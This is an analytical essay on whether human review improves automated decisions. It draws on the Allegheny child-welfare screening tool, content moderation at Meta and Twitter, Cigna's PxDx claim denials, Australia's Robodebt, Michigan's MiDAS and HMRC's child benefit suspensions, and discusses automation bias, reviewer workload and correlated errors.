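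De-Arteaga and colleagues used decisions from January 2015 to December 2017, which covers the time before and after the tool arrived. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate, families with open investigations and cases without a displayed score. This left 11,802 reports. If screeners had simply obeyed the display, they would have treated all cases with the same displayed score alike, whether or not it was correct. They did not:

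| What the display showed | Share the screeners sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| Mandatory flag, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory flag, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11–15, when the correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15, when it was correct or too high | around 30% |

Screeners were best at catching scores that were too low. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points below the correct one, they investigated the highest-risk cases about as often as those with a visible flag. These decisions also seem to have been sound, since among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services in more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15% of the others. Scores that were too high affected screeners' decisions less, except at the very top of the scale.

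The screeners evidently used the tool's score without relying on it alone. Before the tool arrived, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a mandatory flag. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such cases, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at around 45%. This change is evidence against a simpler explanation of the result, that the screeners ignored the tool.

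The study doesn't show that screeners recognised particular scores as errors. A screener might have acted because the call was alarming, without asking why the score was low. In a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) could partly predict the size of a score's error from the case's characteristics. The fault was not random, because a false zero lost information only in cases where there was a history to record. Among cases with the same correct score, those whose displayed score was too low had about 1.7 times the odds of an investigation, probably because they really were riskier.

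The later paper's findings on mistaken flags are also less reassuring. Screeners investigated a larger share of the 41 mistakenly flagged cases than of comparable cases without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. With so few cases, the difference could be chance. Together with the earlier result, it suggests that a mistaken flag had some influence, but less than a correct one.

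The screeners could do this because they had information that the fault did not affect. They had the call itself and could still find the family's correct history in the county's data system. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. That experience may matter, because *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that less experienced screeners follow the scores more closely than do senior colleagues who had worked without them. A county that trains all its staff on the tool could gradually lose the people most able to correct the tool's errors.

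The screeners corrected individual cases but apparently did not discover the fault. They saw only the score, not the values used to calculate it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those values might have exposed the zeros, but might also have led screeners to trust the display and stop opening the records. Software could detect this kind of fault better. A routine program could recalculate a few hundred scores each night from the stored records, or raise an alarm when the share of zeros jumps. But it would find only the contradictions that someone had thought to look for, whereas a screener with the whole file open might notice others.

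### Comparing the tool alone with the tool and a person

Cheng and colleagues also asked what would have happened if the county had removed the screeners and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. They first estimated that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, against 9 points with screeners. The county then supplied corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, ran the numbers again:

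| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The corrected data reversed another finding. In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than screeners using it (51.0% to 46.5%), but in the corrected analysis it was less accurate (48.4% to 50.4%). Stapleton and colleagues sensibly decline to say which is more accurate. The measure also favours the tool, because it scores decisions by how well they match the events the tool predicts, while screeners are trying to judge whether a child is safe now.

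A gap does not prove unfairness, since one group of children may face more danger or need more help. Part of this gap could also come from the cut-off, because the automated policy would have investigated more children overall. Fogliato and colleagues removed that difference by limiting the tool to as many cases as the screeners chose. The automated policy would then have investigated 66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of the rest, a gap of 15 points. With screeners the gap was 9 points, so most of their effect on the gap seems to remain after this adjustment.

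Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never intended the tool to work alone. They instead compared screeners' decisions before and after the tool arrived, using almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019. The gap had been about 11 points, and the tool reduced it by 3.3 points. The tool also narrowed the gap in how often children were taken from their homes. Two of the three researchers helped to build the tool, and Fogliato and colleagues, with a shorter run of data, had found no clear change in the gap. Still, the finding is plausible and doesn't contradict Cheng's, since the tool may have reduced disparities in the screeners' decisions even as the screeners corrected some of the disparities in the tool's recommendations. Rittenhouse's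 comparison is useful to a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, but a county thinking of removing its screeners needs the theoretical one.

Better evidence on children's welfare comes from a randomised trial of a similar tool elsewhere. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for some families and not for others, across 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children in the group with the score, although the teams didn't investigate more families. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that they spent less effort piecing together a family's history when they had the score, and so paid more attention to recent changes.

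Grimon and Mills could not test a group in which the algorithm decided alone, for legal and practical reasons, so they estimated how it would have performed. They concluded that the workers who had the score would probably have done better. One likely reason is that the families at highest risk are not always the ones an investigation would help most. A family at high risk may already be receiving all the help the county can offer, while a visit to a family at moderate risk could prevent an injury. A model could in principle learn to predict the benefit of a visit, but it would need data on what happens to similar families with and without one.

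### New cases and repeated errors

A Facebook post in Polish shows how a new kind of case can get past software. It paired a picture of a striped curtain in the colours of the transgender flag with a caption about curtains that hang themselves and a reference to spring cleaning. The user described themselves as transphobic in their profile. The post encouraged transgender people to kill themselves, but Meta's automated systems missed that message. Meta originally left the post up, and the Oversight Board later overturned that decision.

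Nothing in the post, including the curtains and the cleaning, is unfamiliar by itself, so a filter that looks for strange inputs might have passed it. The meaning comes from the flag, the pun and the profile together. A current model could probably combine them if the pipeline supplied all three, though one case can't establish how often it would succeed. The Board also had far more time than a moderator gets, so its success is little evidence of whether an ordinary reviewer would have understood the post.

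Reviewers are even less reliable at noticing that an error is recurring. In another of the Board's cases, a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of prohibited images, and Meta's software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. Each reviewer could reverse one removal without knowing that colleagues were reversing others of the same cartoon.

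In a small office, someone might mention an odd case to a colleague, and the Allegheny screeners did consult each other when they were unsure. On a large platform, software can spot repeated errors better than people can, because it can count successful appeals against each image in the bank and suspend an image after, say, five in a row. This requires people or some other reliable judge to decide the appeals correctly, and the software must have the authority to suspend images.

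### Declining to apply the rule

Sometimes the software applies a rule correctly and the result is still wrong. During an argument about protests in Russia, a supporter of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". Meta removed the comment because "cowardly" was a negative claim about someone's character. The Board accepted that the removal may have followed from a strict reading of the bullying rule, but found that Meta had ignored the wider context and restricted speech too much.

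Meta's eventual remedy was to warn people before they publish something that may break a rule, so that they can edit it. Over 12 weeks in 2023, more than 100 million pieces of content triggered such a warning. The warnings probably prevent many removals, and they need no reviewer. But the Navalny supporter would only be prompted to find a milder word, when the main question was whether the rule should have applied to a political quarrel at all.

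Cheng and colleagues watched an Allegheny screener face a similar problem. A judge had told the county to look into a family after their child appeared at a juvenile hearing. The family had a long history with public services, and the tool gave the case a 20, the highest possible score. The screener wanted to decline the investigation because the child was already in custody and a home visit would not protect them.

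A language model that knew the purpose of the rule and the whereabouts of the child could presumably have reached the same conclusion. The organisation decides whether the model may act on it. Even the screeners needed a supervisor's approval to set aside a mandatory flag. If software had the same power, people would try to get around the rules, for instance by labelling every insult as satire. A platform could limit the damage by letting the software waive penalties but never increase them, and by having people check a sample of the waivers. Even this would be risky in child welfare, because a wrongly waived investigation can leave a child in danger.

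## When a human check adds little

The Allegheny screeners could assess a phone call and open a family's records, but moderators on a large platform work under very different conditions. Suppose the software flags a million posts a day and one moderator reads each for only 30 seconds. That adds up to about 8,300 hours of reading a day, or some 1,190 moderators reading for seven hours each. Posts arrive at weekends too, so if moderators work five days a week, the platform has to employ nearly 1,670 of them.

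### More cases than people can read

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated what a real company's staff could achieve. They collected all public tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later.

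They then simulated a review queue. A classifier scored every tweet, and moderators read the tweets in order, starting with those that combined a high score with high early engagement. Exposure to hate was measured as the likes, replies and reposts that hateful tweets collected in their first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter had reported, the queue prevented only 24.5% of this exposure on average across six languages. Users reading English, French or German got some protection, but those reading Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese got almost none.

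The simulation assumes that three moderators read each tweet and that each moderator reads 100 an hour, so a platform gets decisions on only about 267 tweets for each eight-hour day a moderator works. Tonneau and colleagues chose these figures to overstate the staff a platform needs. With one reader per tweet, the same staff would review three times as many, though presumably with more mistakes. The simulation also assumes, optimistically, that moderators act soon after a tweet appears.

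Tonneau and colleagues conclude in favour of human review. They estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to hate in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue (some $66 million), and that doing so in all eight languages would have cost 7.9%. They also found that every classifier they tested, including GPT-5.1, which is no longer a leading model, either flagged a great deal of harmless material or missed much of the hate when used alone. Their results are therefore evidence against the limited review Twitter could provide with its reported staff, but much weaker evidence against review that a company funds properly.

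Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, makes a more general argument. Let V be the number of items that need review, L the time it takes to review one properly, and C the reviewers' total time. Proper review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

Otherwise some items go unread, or each gets less attention than it needs. If the platform with a million flags has only 4,000 hours of staff time, either more than half of the flags go unread or each gets about 14 seconds. If this shortage persists, review becomes nominal, in Naito's terms. People keep approving items, and to outsiders the institution seems to work as before.

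Managers may not notice when a heavier workload makes reviewers miss more errors. If a share p of V flags are wrong and reviewers catch a share d of those errors, they catch V × p × d and miss V × p × (1 − d). For example, if a tenth of a million flags are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, they catch 80,000 and miss 20,000. If the number of flags doubles and a tenth are still wrong, reviewers have half as long for each flag. If they then catch only 40% of the errors, the number of overturned flags in a manager's report stays at 80,000, but the number of missed errors rises to 120,000.

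Naito doubts that hiring can solve this for long, because the load can grow by a percentage each year while the staff usually grows by a roughly fixed number. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth. These growth rates are assumed, and Naito says nobody has calibrated the theory. The best evidence Naito cites comes from patent offices. Examiners who had less time per application after a promotion searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid. Unlike a patent office, which has to take whatever people submit, a platform can shorten its queue by raising the threshold for a flag, but it then ignores more violations.

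### Agreeing with the software, and wrongly overruling it

Giving reviewers more time would not eliminate automation bias. Naito traces the concern to Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation leaves people with a task they are bad at, which is watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in an unfamiliar way. If a classifier's flags are right 99% of the time, a moderator who spends 30 seconds on each will see a mistake about once every 50 minutes. At 99.9%, mistakes are more than eight hours apart on average, so many shifts contain none. Naito cites visual search experiments showing that people miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Improving the classifier can therefore make reviewers worse at catching the errors that remain. Explaining the software's output to reviewers has often failed to help.

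Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The software alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people who saw the software's answer 69%, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. When the same experiment used pictures of birds, the software alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the software.

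Those two results fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 measurements from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the usual spread of the scores, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. People with AI did better than people alone (0.64). But compared with whichever of the two was better on its own, the combination did worse:

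| Experiments in the 2024 analysis | Combination against the better of person or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | +0.19 (may be chance) |
| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

Moderation and triage mostly involve choosing among fixed options, a kind of task where combining humans and AI reduced performance on average. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does.

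Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern with generative AI. They used 1,955 measurements from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (−0.35), although only 171 measurements allowed the second comparison. Results were better where people and AI did separate parts of the task. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some details may be wrong. However, the main result agrees with the earlier analysis, which people did by hand.

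This is the best evidence for removing reviewers. If the software is better than the people who check it, letting them overrule it makes the average decision worse. Reviewers also cost money and take time, which these figures mostly leave out.

But average performance is often the wrong measure for a reviewer who can only veto. Suppose software proposes to ban 1,000 accounts and is right about 900. A reviewer clears 60 of the 100 innocent users, but also 80 of the 900 who broke the rules. Correct decisions fall from 900 to 880, so this reviewer would count as a failure in an experiment on accuracy. Yet wrongful bans fall from 100 to 40. If a missed violation counts as one unit of harm and a wrongful ban as nine, total harm falls from 900 units to 440. The experiments also provide little evidence about reviewers who can look up facts the software lacks, which is where the Allegheny screeners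 were most useful.

### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

Some checks add nothing because nobody really carries them out. The American health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which checks each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. Cigna can pay matching claims automatically. The rest go to one of the company's doctors for refusal, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

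In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that 50 refusals took ten seconds. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken a full year of work at a minute each.

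Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer finally read the file and ruled for van Terheyden.

Before Cigna introduced its hasty reviews, it paid for many cheap tests without any review, because refusing a claim properly could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time. When the company considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it was paying every claim for that test without looking at the file. It expected the change to produce 17,800 refusals and save about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $135 per refusal. Even half an hour of a doctor's time per claim would use up much of that saving, so the system made financial sense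 only if doctors spent very little time on each one.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the review comes after treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, argued that it only identified claims the company had a right to refuse.

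The courts have not settled the facts. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, and on that basis let part of the case continue. According to Courthouse News, he rejected the idea that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The order also helped Cigna, because three of the six patients had no evidence against the company's statement that PxDx had never handled their claims. The parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that they were still taking testimony as of August 2026 and that the trial was set for November 30, 2027.

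If Cigna's list was as reliable as Muney believed, the doctors' signatures added almost nothing. If it was unreliable, 1.2 seconds would not have been enough to find the mistakes. Either way, openly automating the refusals would have been more honest, because patients would have known that no doctor had considered their case.

### What a weak check can hide

Ben Green thinks that many laws invite this kind of arrangement. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and manuals on how people should oversee algorithms in government, and found two flaws. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them. And because the policies assume that they can, an agency may adopt an algorithm that would otherwise look too inaccurate or too unfair to use, even though the reviewer does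 not make it better.

Green argues for limits on when governments may use algorithms, not for letting the algorithms decide alone. Under these rules, an agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the explanation, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. Green would forbid an algorithm that violates basic rights or is untrustworthy, even with a person in charge. This seems right for benefits or policing, where a wrong decision can ruin someone's life, but the procedure would be burdensome for every change to a spam filter.

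A weak check also affects who takes the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In Naito's summary, the person absorbs responsibility without having kept meaningful control. Suppose a moderator has 14 seconds per flag and approves a ban that turns out to be wrong. The company's log will record which employee confirmed the ban, but probably not who chose the threshold or decided how many moderators to hire.

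Cigna's letter to van Terheyden carried a medical director's name, and press reports later named three of the doctors and gave the number of claims each had refused. The doctors had professional duties and were not blameless, but they had not written the list, and Cigna sent them monthly scorecards showing how fast they cleared PxDx cases.

### What waiting and reading cost

Even an accurate check does harm while posts wait for it. Suppose the million flagged posts each wait four hours for a moderator, and 60% of them break a rule. The platform must either leave 600,000 violating posts visible for those four hours or hide all million, including 400,000 harmless ones. If a post contains a threat or someone's home address, most of the harm may happen during the wait.

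Review also harms some of the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit in which American moderators said viewing violent and abusive material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Ranking the queue by severity protects users, but moderators then spend more of the day on the worst material. Having three people read each post, as in the simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, reduces errors but exposes three people instead of one. Tonneau and colleagues warned their annotators beforehand and let them withdraw at any time, a freedom that moderators with a daily quota are unlikely to have.

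Automatic removal can spare moderators some exposure to disturbing material. Hash matching, for instance, can remove known pictures of abuse without anyone looking at them again. If a system removes a million posts a day, users contest one removal in twenty, and people review only those, moderators see 50,000 posts a day instead of a million. A company that takes its moderators' health into account has a good reason to limit review before removal to cases where a person is likely to change the outcome. It can also blur pictures, turn off sound and limit the hours anyone spends on such material, though these measures slow the work down.

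### What a working check needs

Much of this evidence concerns reviewers who had too little time, knew nothing that the software didn't, or had reasons to agree with it. Organisations can change all three conditions. Writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) explain that a check works when a tool gives a narrow output, such as a risk score, and a person who knows the wider situation decides whether it makes sense. The tool and the person do different jobs, which fits the finding by Vaccaro and colleagues on separate parts of a task.

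Relins and Birks argue that a human check adds little when a general-purpose model writes a whole analysis, because the reviewer can find its errors only by doing the analysis again. This is too strong as a general rule, since a person can often check a quotation or a date in seconds. For moderation, it is a good reason to show reviewers the post itself as well as a model's summary, because an accurate summary can still omit that the post is a joke.

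The reviewer also needs enough time. Naito suggests that an organisation measure how much by plotting the daily workload against the number of mistakes found later, then keep the workload below the point where mistakes start to rise. A moderator may need only ten seconds for a nude picture but ten minutes to read a quarrel between two users with a long history.

Besides the score and the flagged item, a reviewer should be able to see the surrounding conversation, the rule in question and the data behind the score, and to ask for anything missing. It may help to let reviewers form a view before they see the software's label, so that they don't start from its answer.

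The reviewer must have the authority to stop the action, and the software must then carry out the reviewer's decision. Discord's staff cleared thousands of users, but its system kept them banned.

It is hard to ensure that moderators aren't penalised for disagreeing with a classifier. Few companies would punish them openly, but if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a five-minute form, moderators with a quota of 600 cases a day lose the time for several cases each time they disagree. Cigna's monthly scorecards measured speed, and nothing in the reports about them suggests that a doctor gained anything by opening a file. An organisation should allow extra time for disagreements and judge reviewers on whether their decisions hold up.

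Even a check with all of these features may fail, so the organisation has to test it. Tonneau and colleagues hid four known examples of hate, scams or adult content in each batch of 2,500 tweets, and annotators who missed any of them had to redo the whole batch. A platform could similarly flag some harmless posts on purpose to see whether moderators are approving every flag. It would need more than four, because a reviewer who catches half of the errors would still pass a test of four about one time in sixteen. It should also compare the software's decisions with the reviewers' on the same cases. If the reviewers don't reduce the total harm, the organisation should redesign the check or drop it.

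No platform could review a million flags a day this thoroughly, but it only needs to do so for flags that would lead to a ban. Suppose those make up 2% of the total. Spending five minutes on each would take about 1,670 hours a day, or 238 moderators working seven hours. That is a fifth of the 1,190 moderators needed to spend 30 seconds on every flag, and each person facing a ban would get ten times as much attention. The other 980,000 flags would lead to milder actions that the platform can undo, though it would need other ways to find mistakes among them.

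## How one error is repeated across many cases

Mistakes in unreviewed automated actions often share a cause. A program with a wrong rule applies it to every case that fits, whereas a hundred reviewers who each make occasional mistakes will mostly make them on different cases. Errors that tend to occur together are called *correlated*.

Suppose 1,000 similar cases go to separate reviewers who each get 10% wrong, independently of one another. The organisation can expect about 100 mistakes, and the total will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. Now suppose a single rule decides all 1,000 cases, and there is a 10% chance that the rule is wrong for cases of this kind. The expected number of mistakes is still 100, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. In general, for n cases with an error rate of p and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the standard deviation of the number of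 mistakes is

√( n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ] )

This gives about 9 when ρ is 0, 95 when ρ is 0.1, and 300 when ρ is 1. Comparing average accuracy would not reveal any difference between these systems.

Separate reviewers can also stop a run of errors. If each reviewer who meets a faulty case has a 1 in 50 chance of recognising the fault and getting it fixed, the chance that the fault remains after 200 cases is below 2%. The 1 in 50 figure is generous, since the Allegheny screeners corrected individual scores without discovering the fault behind them. Reviewers who share training and guidance also make some of the same mistakes.

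A second check by the same software is hardly independent. During the war in Gaza, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove content from the region. The Oversight Board describes a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital that Meta removed based on a classifier's score. Meta also rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier's score, and no person looked at the video at either stage.

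One advantage of correlated errors is that an organisation can correct every affected case at once when it finds the cause. The harm done by then depends on how fast the system works and who can stop it.

### What Robodebt automated

Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings while receiving welfare. A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023, and a law blog's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the report's overview.

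The Department of Human Services had for years compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. A discrepancy only started an enquiry. Robodebt changed what followed:

| Stage | Before | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing cases | About 20,000 files a year, with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment | 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years |
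| Finding an explanation | An officer reads the file and contacts the recipient | The recipient gets a letter and has to explain the discrepancy online |
| If there is no explanation | The officer requires detailed pay records from the employer | The software divides the employer's total evenly over the period |
| Raising a debt | May follow once the officer has this evidence | Follows automatically, sometimes with a 10% penalty |

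After pilots in 2015 and a limited release to around 1,000 people, the department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. These letters started as many cases each week as its officers used to review in a year.

### How averaging made honest claims look false

Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. Robodebt replaced each fortnight's earnings with an average. Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The student then stops claiming and earns $2,000 in each of the next 13 fortnights. The employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole financial year as the period of work.

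| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| What the student told the department | $0 | Nothing, as there was no claim |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The student now appears to have hidden $1,000 of earnings in every fortnight on benefits. Suppose the full benefit was $600 and fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $150. The software would calculate that the student, who owes nothing, was overpaid by $425 a fortnight, or $5,525 in total. A 10% penalty would bring the debt to about $6,078.

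These mistakes did not cancel out, because people mostly claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, and averaging overstates their earnings in those fortnights. Averaging is accurate for someone with the same income all year, but Peter Whiteford analysed data that the Department of Social Services had given the commission and found that almost no one with earnings had a steady income (ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* summarises the work). In an article for Austaxpolicy, Whiteford adds that students are especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

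### Who had to prove what

Robodebt no longer required the department to find evidence of a debt and instead made the recipient find evidence against one, sometimes for work done five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and others refused to help.

Many people never had a real chance to respond. The department used the addresses on its files, which were often years out of date, and left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would reply online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of recipients made contact. When people didn't reply, the software averaged their earnings. It also averaged the earnings of people who logged in and confirmed that the employer's total was correct, without warning them that a truthful answer could produce a debt. By 27 January 2017 the department had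 raised debts based on averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

An officer could probably have cleared up many of these cases by asking when the person had worked. But putting staff back would not have been enough. In a manual version of the scheme that the department also ran in 2015, employees handled the cases but still relied on the employer's total when a recipient didn't respond. The old procedure protected people because officers had to look for evidence before raising a debt, and the manual version dropped that requirement.

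### Why it continued, and what it cost

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The department paused the scheme to make improvements, then resumed it. According to the Australian Government's response to the commission, most of the people affected by Robodebt were targeted after early 2017, in a phase that included 681,292 reviews.

Correlation explains how the error reached so many people so quickly, but not why it lasted nearly three more years. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, and the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four others. The Ombudsman concluded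 in April 2017 that the scheme was lawful, and averaging continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019.

The government eventually promised to withdraw about $1.763 billion of debts, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). Around 381,000 people had by then paid roughly $751 million, some of it through forced recovery. The government agreed to refund what it had wrongly collected and pay a $112 million settlement. In June 2026 the court approved another $475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some recipients did owe something, so the $1.763 billion does not measure how far the calculations were off. The court's summary includes about 13,000 people who had paid more than they owed.

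The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government make the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions available to independent experts and give frontline staff better ways to report problems. Anyone who saw the averaging rule could have found the fault with pencil and paper. But managers would still have had to act on the finding, and some officials were hiding it.

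### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan made a very similar mistake. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties, often without any employee deciding the case. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system had been wrong in 93% of the cases checked so far. That figure is still widely quoted, but it comes from an early, partial review. The final results are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), which covers the fraud penalties that people had not appealed:

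| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 41-percentage-point gap is consistent with investigators catching many of the computer's errors. It does not show that adding an investigator would have halved the error rate for the other cases, because the agency did not assign cases to investigators at random. The cases that reached an investigator may have had stronger evidence from the start, or their claimants may have been more likely to reply.

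In most reversals, the agency found that it had overpaid the claimant but that the claimant had not intended to commit fraud. Software can establish an overpayment from accurate records, but intent usually depends on facts that payroll files don't contain, such as whether someone misunderstood a question on a form.

An earlier count helps to explain the 44%. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and had reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. If someone was out of work for eight weeks and then earned $1,300 in each of the next five, the average was $500 in all 13 weeks, so the person seemed to have worked while claiming. Reversals involving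 this fault made up about a third of the staff-involved cases reviewed by then, so staff had evidently relied on the same averages as the computer.

Some of these reversals reflect missing evidence rather than proof of innocence. The US Department of Labor had disallowed the averaging, so the agency reversed any finding that relied on it unless the employer supplied week-by-week wages, which many were reluctant to do.

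Along with averaging, a major fault in importing data seems to have been a shared cause of the errors. According to records obtained by the Detroit Free Press, whose report appears in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, the fault meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed. The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015.

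### Britain's child benefit suspensions

Child Benefit is a payment to families living in the UK, and some people keep receiving it after they move abroad. To find them, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, had the Home Office match claimants against airline data. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes a careful pilot followed by a much less careful rollout.

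In the 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 people and asked them for evidence. It found that 61% of them were ineligible.

HMRC dropped this first check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that HMRC left it out of around 23,500 enquiries "in order to streamline the process". According to the auditors, the experienced staff HMRC had planned to use were not available in time, and HMRC considered the check too complicated for the temporary workers who replaced them. It moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension.

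HMRC told the auditors that employees, not software, decided on every suspension. But they all worked from the same travel data, so a gap in it could lead them all to the same mistake. The data recorded planned trips, so a family that cancelled a holiday could appear to have left the country. It covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came back by ferry could appear to be still abroad. People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and cross the land border, which left no flight into the UK to record. HMRC's chief executive reported in a letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry, or 90%, were eligible (Marks, 2026).

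By late July 2026, HMRC had confirmed about 14,400 of the claimants in the rollout as eligible and 9,300 as ineligible. About 61% of the suspensions in closed cases had therefore affected people it later accepted as eligible, compared with 39% in the pilot. The missing payroll check explains only part of this. When HMRC ran a simpler version of the check that autumn, it restored payments to 5,327 people, a little over a third of those it eventually accepted. The Home Office had also searched five years of travel instead of one, a change that HMRC had not planned and did not notice until the rollout had begun. This made HMRC more likely to question a claim for a child born after the trip.

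HMRC says the results were worse because it began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone, without documents. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, so a few of the 14,400 may not have been eligible. But the Northern Irish cases show a clear fault in the matching.

The speed of the rollout made the damage worse. HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and more than 5,000 in the week of October 20. It recognised the problem around the middle of October, when calls from claimants were rising, but it opened another 9,839 enquiries in the weeks of October 13 and 20.

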